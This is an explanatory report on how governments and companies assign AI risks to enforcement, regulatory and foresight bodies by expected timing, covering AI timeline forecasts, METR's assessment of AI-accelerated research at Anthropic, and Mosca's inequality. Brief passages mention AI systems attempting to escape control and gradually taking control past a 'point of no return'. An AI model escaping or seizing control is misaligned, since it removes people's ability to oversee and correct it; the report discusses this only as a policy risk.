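# Assigning AI risks to institutions by how soon they are expected

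## Sorting risks by time and the three kinds of institution

Governments and AI companies divide responsibility for AI risks among many bodies, partly by how soon they expect each risk to cause harm. They tend to assign current harms to bodies that enforce existing rules, risks a few years off to bodies that write rules, and distant risks to bodies that study possible futures. Lawyers, forecasters and scholars of technology policy have each studied parts of this practice, but no established theory covers all of it.

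In AI-assisted hacking, for example, a person uses an AI model to find weaknesses in software and break in through them. If EU officials expect serious damage from this now, the police go after the hackers, and the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, deals with the company that built the model. If they expect it in three years, they have time to change the law, so the work falls to the Commission, which drafts legislation, and to the Parliament and Council, which negotiate the text. If they expect it in fifteen years, there is nothing yet to enforce and little that anyone could usefully draft, so the question would probably go to a team that studies future threats, such as the one at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

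ENISA publishes a yearly report on current threats and keeps a list of ten emerging threats likely to matter by 2030, according to its *Cyber Threats* page. "Abuse of AI" is ninth on the 2024 list. In 2026, hacking with AI is a current threat. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists misuse and crime among the AI risks that have already caused real harm.

### Compliance, regulation and foresight

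Operational compliance means applying existing rules to present products and conduct, through audits, incident reports and penalties. The EU's AI Office does this for companies that build general-purpose AI models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office has been able to demand documents, examine models and fine companies under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026.

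Strategic regulation means making or revising rules for risks that officials expect within a few years. In November 2025, for example, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. It would delay the start of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Since the AI Office is part of the Commission, one institution both drafts and enforces rules. Compliance and regulation are best understood as kinds of work, which may or may not be done by separate organisations.

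A foresight body studies possible futures and advises, usually without power to bind anyone. Canada's federal government has one, Policy Horizons Canada. For its report *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), it asked around 500 officials, foresight experts and others how likely each of 35 possible disruptions was, how much impact it would have, and when it could occur. The average answer for "Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure" was four years, and for "Artificial intelligence runs wild" six. Respondents could choose anything from one year to more than ten, but every disruption averaged at least three years and less than ten. A foresight body may therefore be looking at the same years as a legislature, but it differs in what it can do about them. Policy Horizons Canada describes its scenarios as neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policy.

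### Risk horizon and lead time

The four years in the Canadian survey is a risk horizon, the estimated time until a risk could cause serious harm. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, which draws on a survey of expert opinion, ranks "Adverse outcomes of AI" 30th on the two-year outlook and 5th on the ten-year outlook, the largest rise of any risk. That ranking shows growing concern, but it doesn't give a risk horizon. When the same respondents picked the top risk for 2026 itself, AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers. The category has no single horizon because it covers both harms that have begun and harms that may be decades away, so an official would need to divide it into narrower risks before assigning them to institutions.

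Lead time is the time from an institution's decision to act on a risk until protection is working. The AI Act gives a rough idea of how long this can be. It entered into force in August 2024, its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed in August 2026. The European Commission used the year between duties and enforcement to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and build the staff skills it would need. Going from law to enforceable duties therefore took two years, not counting the time spent drafting and negotiating the law. If a risk is three years away and protection takes two years, the decision has to come within one year.

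### Reasons for sorting by time

Christoph calls the AI Office unit that oversees the riskiest general-purpose models small, and the pool of outside experts able to evaluate them "thinner still". He cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office short of staff has to set priorities, and urgency is an easy way to rank risks. The World Internet Conference recommends a version of this, with prompt containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and sustained monitoring for effects that build up slowly and leave more time to act. It makes an exception for widespread, hard-to-reverse harms, for which it recommends testing and capability limits before a system's release, regardless of when the harms are expected.

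Scarcity has sharper effects in poorer countries. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with national AI strategies from thirteen countries. Where these documents discussed safety at all, they focused overwhelmingly on near-term matters such as disinformation, data privacy and job losses. One explanation is that governments short of money for health and electricity sensibly leave uncertain risks for later. Iluobe and Selvan only partly accept this explanation. They point out that dependence on foreign technology is a long-term risk, but it is building up now, while governments choose their suppliers.

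Enforcement and foresight also call for different skills. An enforcement officer has to know what the law requires and how to test a model against it, while a foresight analyst has to reason about events that may never happen. Policy Horizons Canada (2024) has a separate competencies framework for foresight, meant to help public servants assess and improve their proficiency.

Institutions also differ in their legal powers. An enforcer needs a rule that someone has broken, and for a risk fifteen years away there may be no such rule. Policy Horizons Canada, by contrast, does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions, according to its *About Us* page. Risks also differ in how much territory a response must cover. Iluobe and Selvan argue that domestic regulation and cooperation from companies can in principle deal with many present harms, whereas the concentration of AI-enabled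 power in a few states or firms needs international agreement.

Finally, many people do not want to regulate something that may never come. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) separates "observable" risks, such as bias and job losses, from "speculative" ones. It puts superintelligence with the wrong goals in the second group, with a timeline of "5-10+ years" and no observed cases. It argues that money and attention spent on speculative risks go to safeguards that nobody can design until the technology exists. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes a milder line and would treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test. Its model is American nuclear regulation, which combines long-range risk modelling with lessons from accidents such as Three Mile Island. It concedes that the main objection to this comparison is that nuclear regulators could learn from accidents, while people who fear an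 AI catastrophe often describe one that allows no second attempt. It replies that most AI failures today are visible and gradual, which is fair, but later ones may not be. The low end of the first paper's estimate, five years, is also a weak reason to wait, because the AI Act needed two years to go from law to enforcement.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problems of regulating both too early and too late. He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know what they are while they can still change the technology, and that this is seldom the case. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", in words that Genus and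 Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but no one could have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the harms are easy to see, but they are hard to undo because so many other technologies have developed around the car.

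Sorting risks by time divides the dilemma between institutions without removing it. Foresight bodies work in the period when steering is easy but knowledge is poor, and compliance bodies work in the period when knowledge is good but change is difficult.

Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless as a remedy. He recommended choosing options whose mistakes will show up quickly and cost little to reverse, and keeping alternatives open. Croy objects that this advice depends on the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and someone in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution from cars could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. In Croy's view, people can foresee some of the consequences of most technologies before it is too late to act. The electric car of 1990 was new, for example, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of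 the car in 1908.

The historical record supports a softer form of the dilemma. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often worked. Sometimes the technology was new but the route to harm was familiar, as with pollutants from combustion. In other cases, such as civil aviation and nuclear power, a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. Regulation still lagged, but it caught up. Parson says this success depends on avoiding sudden collapses or irreversible losses while the rules are catching up. Parson also finds that risks are harder to manage when they come from broad, loosely defined capabilities or depend heavily on how people respond to a technology. General-purpose AI seems to fit both descriptions, which is a reason for caution about taking reassurance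 from the history of cars and aircraft.

The Cambridge-based Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends focusing on the medium term, by studying what current AI research could lead to over the next 5 to 15 years. It calls this period a possible "sweet spot", near enough for the work to rest on visible trends but far enough off that the effects are not yet entrenched. The length of the period depends on how far ahead anyone can predict the results of AI research, and the proposal has no way of measuring that.

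The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law, is a separate difficulty that can arise even when everybody understands the harm. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland takes the example of privacy. Legislators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time, and by the time the rules apply, their wording no longer fits the technology. Some products then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. The Digital Omnibus shows a related delay, in which the law has to wait for technical standards and for the arrangements for checking systems against them. The Commission tied the postponement of the high-risk duties to the readiness of both.

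The pacing problem most affects the middle group of risks. A legislature can take on a risk because it is three years away and still be negotiating when the harm begins.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Sorting risks by time assumes that each risk has a date. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how writers on AI ethics used "near-term" and "long-term" and found that they mixed four dimensions together, each a matter of degree. A single author could define near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is.

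The table applies the four dimensions to two examples. The first is a parole board using scores from a system biased against some racial groups, and the second is a hacking ability that no model has yet.

| Dimension | Question | Biased parole scores | Future hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | When does the AI ability exist? | Now | Later |
| Impacts | When do people feel the effects? | Now, and for decades | Perhaps within days of its first use |
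| Certainty | How well does anyone understand them? | Bias is measurable now; later effects are harder to trace | Poorly, until such a model exists |
| Extremity | How large could they be? | Grave for individuals, large in total | Possibly very large in one event |

The parole case is the kind that Prunkl and Whittlestone worry will be overlooked. The system exists today, so sorting by date of capability assigns it to a compliance body, which can test the scores for bias and order a correction. But a person who stays in prison longer because of a bad score also loses earnings, and the loss may affect their children. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from present algorithms could have lasting, even irreversible, consequences for inequality, and whether applications that need large amounts of data are already changing what people expect of privacy. A body that audits this year's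 scores has little reason to follow such effects for thirty years, and a foresight body with a list of future technologies may leave the system out because it is not new.

Catastrophic AI risks may also be near-term, though people have often treated them as distant. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, the panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" covers very different events, since either a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses would qualify. The figures are judgements and cannot settle what will happen, but an official who files extreme risks under "long-term" is departing from the panel's opinion.

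Confusing the dimensions can also lead people to argue about the wrong question. Prunkl and Whittlestone recall that Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was over whether work done now could help, and a better forecast would not have resolved it.

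Which institution gets a risk depends on evidence, legal authority and politics as well as time, and sometimes time plays no visible part. As Christoph describes it, the Digital Omnibus would give the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both the system and the model. Supervision would depend on who built the product, regardless of when a harm is expected.

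## How arrival dates are estimated and how fast they change

The best-known AI forecasts estimate when AI will reach a stated ability, and officials have to work out when harm might follow. These timeline forecasts are probability distributions over dates, but forecasters often report only the median, the date by which they put the chance at 50%. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying experts, extending measured trends, modelling how AI speeds up AI research, or relying on their own judgement, and many combine several of these methods.

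### Surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first in a series of surveys, drew answers from 352 machine-learning researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that could do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers, 1,714 of whom answered this question. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey's estimate of 2060. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came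 out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median of a small panel of researchers moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

The 2047 figure depends heavily on wording. Half the respondents named the year by which they thought the milestone had a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers averaged 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers came to 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they did not know which was more accurate. They also asked a question that sounds nearly the same, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the result was 2116. They could not explain the gap of about seventy years.

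Some newer surveys ask people inside AI companies how much AI already helps them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes two at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its researchers' median estimate of their productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 was two times in February 2026, and the average estimate for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was four times. Todd accepts that the gain was growing fast but doubts its size, because an earlier study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

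### Extending measured trends

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also produces the measurement that forecasters have most often extrapolated. This measurement, the METR time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It is easily confused with a risk horizon, but it does not directly measure how far away a danger is. A METR time horizon of one year means that a model can finish work that would take a person a year. As AI improves, METR time horizons get longer and many risks get closer.

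Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the METR time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. To get an arrival date from this trend, a forecaster also has to choose the time horizon an AI must reach. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the measure to estimate when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought this required, at 80% success, from three years to one. That threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, it would by itself bring the date forward by about six months.

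By August the group had come to regard this as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, which gives

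time remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The date is sensitive to the inputs. A METR study had measured uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029. Starting from 2 with a doubling time of three and a half months, roughly the rate in Anthropic's staff surveys, moves it to about November 2027.

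The rate of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Forecasters still have to decide whether this was a one-time gain or a lasting change in the rate.

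### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Another kind of forecast starts from the possibility that AI will do more and more of the research that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this process into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. If the loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even when the supply of computing power stays fixed. Davidson is least sure of the second step, because researchers need computing power to test ideas, and extra labour may achieve little without it.

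Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how much such models derive from a single number. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress while training compute, the computing power used to build models, grows as before, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to account for all the extra speed. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to around tenfold, with wide uncertainty. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would take about five times the labour instead of nine.

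### Judgement and track records

Forecasters usually change their models' estimates before publishing them. The AI Futures Project's members each weight several methods and then adjust the result. Eli Lifland, for example, has given a later arrival date for the automated coder than his model's estimate, to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared different groups' forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that a reader who had taken the leaders' "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. But progress was rapid over those 18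 months, and people inclined to predict rapid progress might have looked worse in a slower period.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its changes of mind in unusual detail. It became known for *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to a note added later, 2027 was the most likely single year, and the median estimates were somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027* had already reported at publication that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 during the writing and that other members had later dates. It asked readers to think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

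Lifland's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks then moved later, from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November, after corrections to AI Futures Project's old model and early results from a new one. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists news articles with substantial errors, including one in the Guardian. Some compared the group's earlier most likely year with its later median, which made the change look larger than it was.

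In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this to about 75%. By April, their forecast dates were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues' reasons included METR's revised measurements, strong results from new models and a faster estimated doubling time. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

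The November update was about a different milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human research team in the world working without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers, whereas a superhuman AI researcher also has to choose good research questions and experiments. The November date therefore can't be put in the same series as the April dates, which were for an automated coder. It should instead be compared with Kokotajlo's August forecast, which gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

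The methods behind the November forecast gave different dates. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps gave mid 2028, while the group's full model, restricted to cases that fitted the latest evidence, gave a median of February 2027. A METR report published five days before the forecast influenced the authors most.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

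The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. After October 2025, the scores grew at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

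Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full version, the redactions included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing speed-up. Davidson points out that they also covered the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.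 A government relying on the report can therefore examine the rise in test scores but has to trust METR about its cause.

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it historically had. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November 2026. They mostly attributed the surprise to faults in their forecasting model rather than to the new estimate being too high, but reached no firm conclusions about what those faults were.

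### Reasons for doubt

Sceptics question what the scores measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts the central finding but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to messier work, such as running a research programme. METR made the same point and added that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers, however, saw signs that this might change soon.

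The acceleration is also harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the evidence from public models alone is also consistent with Claude Mythos Preview being a single jump while the underlying rate stayed the same. Scores from unreleased models count against that explanation, but outsiders cannot test those models.

Some people who believe the acceleration is real are unsure where it will lead. Davidson has shifted strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but thinks computing power could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR's evidence doesn't test that view, since the pace of progress has only doubled so far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, with nobody slowing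 down, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

These objections are good reasons to widen the range around 2027, but weaker reasons to return to the dates of the 2023 survey, because even the lower estimates of acceleration mean progress is faster than before.

### How far the dates moved per month

Dividing the change in the median arrival date by the time between two forecasts gives a rough rate of revision. The figures below are calculated from the published dates, some as vague as "mid 2028".

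| Milestone and source | Between forecasts made in | Change in median | Months moved per calendar month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, surveys reported by Grace and colleagues | 2016 and 2022 | 1 year earlier | 0.2 earlier |
| The same | 2022 and 2023 | 13 years earlier | About 13 earlier |
| AI matching top experts, Lifland | April and November 2025 | About 4 years later | About 7 later |
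| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | January and April 2026 | About 18 months earlier | About 6 earlier |
| Automated coder, Kokotajlo | April and August 2026 | About 7 months earlier | About 1.6 earlier |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | August and November 2026 | At least 12 months earlier | At least 4 earlier |

The time left before a forecast date also shrinks as months pass, even if the forecast stays the same. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was nearly four years away, and by April it was a little over two. An official who treated the median as a deadline and needed two years to put protection in place, as the EU did with the AI Act, would have had almost two years to spare in January and almost none in April.

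Good forecasts can move in both directions, since a forecaster who could tell which way the next revision would go should already have made it. But some of the November jump may have been a late correction. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and that six weeks before METR published, an Anthropic document had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A forecast can therefore change suddenly more because a report was published than because the technology suddenly changed.

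### What a single date leaves out

Officials often receive a forecast as one date, and most of the forecast disappears on the way. The August forecasts for an automated coder show how much:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

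A minister briefed only on Lifland's median would expect an automated coder in January 2030, without knowing that Lifland saw a 10% chance of it within ten months and a 10% chance that it would take more than forty years. A minister given only the medians would also miss how closely the three forecasts agree about the near future. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, while their medians are more than two years apart. The early dates may matter more than the medians to an institution worried about being caught unprepared, but choosing between them requires a decision rule.

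The conditions attached to forecasts also get lost. The August forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, and Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science. A legislature deciding whether to slow AI development would misuse such a date by treating it as a prediction that holds whatever the legislature does.

### From an ability to a harm

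Even a perfect forecast of when AI will have an ability would not give a risk horizon. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to. Before such a system harms anyone, a company has to build it, someone has to misuse it or it has to go wrong by itself, and existing protections have to fail. Some of these steps could take years, but others could be very quick, especially if the developer uses the system internally before any regulator has seen it.

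An AI ability can reach a level that warrants attention while the expected harm is still small. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

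An institution's deadline for acting can also fall before any visible harm. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If AI took control gradually, that point could pass before anyone saw a disaster. An institution that waited until the expected date of harm would then act too late, even if its estimate was correct.

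Forecasters can estimate harm directly, as the 2026 expert panel on catastrophic AI risks did. Such an estimate is closer to what an official needs than a date for an automated coder, but it is harder to check, because years may pass before any result shows whether a forecast of a rare catastrophe was too high or too low. Researchers can compare a forecast about coding with new test results every few months.

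## Rules for turning an estimated date into an assignment

Once officials have an estimated date for a risk, they need a rule for deciding who should act on it and when. The simplest rules use only the date. Others also depend on how long protection takes to build, how bad the harm could be, or what an institution could learn by waiting. Some come from cryptography and game theory and weren't designed for dividing work between institutions, so applying them to AI risks takes some interpretation.

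### Fixed windows

Under a fixed-window rule, officials divide the future into periods and assign each risk to whoever is responsible for the period in which they expect it. Britain's government, for example, uses set periods when it assesses national risks. Anthropic's chief executive applied the idea to AI in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorts AI risks into three groups and suggests a response to each.

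| Window | Examples | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Short term: present or imminent | Bias, privacy, copyright, misinformation | Company research, and proposals already before Congress |
| Medium term: two to three years | Large-scale misuse of AI in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and hacking | New laws, including compulsory safety tests before release |
| Long term: no date given | Loss of control over highly autonomous AI | Work on nearer risks as practice |

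Amodei considered severity as well as timing. He put the medium term first because he thought it had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported. He suggested that one institution, rather than a separate one for each window, oversee a testing system that could cover bias, biological misuse and attempts by AI systems to escape control. His choice was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement agency.

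The medium-term window ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so Amodei's warning can be checked. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the hard steps in causing biological harm, though incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated from this to a "substantial risk" that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years if nobody put safeguards in place.

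Amodei's warning about abilities has held up fairly well. According to the World Internet Conference, safety tests now commonly find high-risk abilities in cyberattacks and in access to dangerous knowledge. In April 2026 an international group of experts warned that AI's progress at tasks such as designing pathogens was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse, which is a weaker claim than saying AI can supply every missing step. Unlike AI-assisted fraud and hacking, biological misuse has not become a frequent real-world problem. This doesn't refute his warning, which was about a world without safeguards, because Anthropic had already added some by the time he testified. But he gave no probability and no test for "all the missing pieces", so nobody can say exactly how accurate he was.

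Fixed windows are easy to explain, but a label such as "medium term" can stay in use after the dates it stood for have passed. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) adopted Amodei's three windows two years after his testimony. It put cybersecurity breaches in the near term but still put biological weapons in the medium term, although Amodei's two to three years were already running out. Abiri may have had good reasons for expecting the biological risk later than Amodei did, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell a new estimate from a copied one. Giving each window calendar dates and sorting the risks again on a fixed schedule would both help.

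Some risks also belong in several windows. Amodei placed AI's effects on employment in more than one, and expected them to take a different form in each. Finally, a window can be too short for the work assigned to it. For example, a legislature may be assigned a risk when less time remains than a law like the EU's AI Act takes.

### Lead time and Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who studies quantum computing and cryptography, proposed a rule that takes this into account. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most online communication. Nobody has built one yet, but attackers can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore argued that organisations must replace this encryption before the computers arrive, and earlier still if their secrets have to last.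 Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, gave the rule as an inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the information must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the systems, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. A message sent just before the change is finished, y years from now, must stay secret until x + y years from now. If z is less than x + y, an attacker who kept a copy can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

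If a quantum computer that can break current encryption is 15 years away, a hospital that needs four years to change its systems and must keep its records secret for 25 years needs 29 years in total, so it should have started 14 years ago. A company that also needs four years to change its systems, but whose messages matter for only one year, needs five years in total and could wait ten years to start. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives estimates that also vary by sector: health records need 25 to 50 years of secrecy or more and take two to five years to move to new encryption, while national security information may need 75 years of secrecy and take ten years or more to move.

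For many AI risks, x is zero because protection only has to be working when the harm would otherwise happen. The inequality then becomes y > z. Mosca warned that in encryption this would mean systems collapsing with no quick fix. Applied to AI, the rule is to start when lead time exceeds the risk horizon. But the last safe time to start is when the two are equal, because an institution that starts later expects to finish after the harm begins.

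Some AI decisions may have lasting effects. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can keep copies for years and combine them with tools that don't exist yet. A regulator would have to decide before the release, considering what people could do with the model over its whole useful life.

The inequality shows whether work must start. It doesn't determine which institution should do it, but it does rule out some assignments. For example, if lead time already exceeds the risk horizon, a foresight body that can only advise should not be solely in charge.

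A common error is to count how long a change takes but not the delay before it starts. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, counts both. If both networks began in 2026, they would finish around 2029 to 2031, well before a quantum computer arrived, even in the early case of 2035. In the scenarios it tried, the networks were in danger only if they waited until around 2033 to start and the computer came early. The main obstacle was therefore getting people to agree to act. A government's lead time leaves out the same delay because it is counted from the decision. Governments can't always make up for that delay by hurrying. Mosca warned that a rushed change would be expensive and disruptive and would introduce new weaknesses.

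Mosca's inequality also has a sharp cut-off. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, describes it as a binary rule that uses a single estimate. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) softens the cut-off by turning the margin x + y − z into a score. A margin of minus five years scores 0, zero scores 2.5, and plus five years scores 5. It repeats the calculation with the quantum computer 5, 10 and 15 years away, and treats these dates as planning scenarios, not predictions. Under this method, a service just short of the cut-off stays on the list for review. The five-year margin is still a choice, and the score doesn't show how likely each date is.

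### A worked example

With a full probability distribution, an official can calculate the chance of being too late. Suppose the time until a harm follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This allows for a long tail of late dates. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8 and the median is m years, the chance that the harm comes within t years is

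Φ(ln(t ÷ m) ÷ 0.8),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a median of six years, about two-thirds of the probability falls between 2.7 and 13.4 years.

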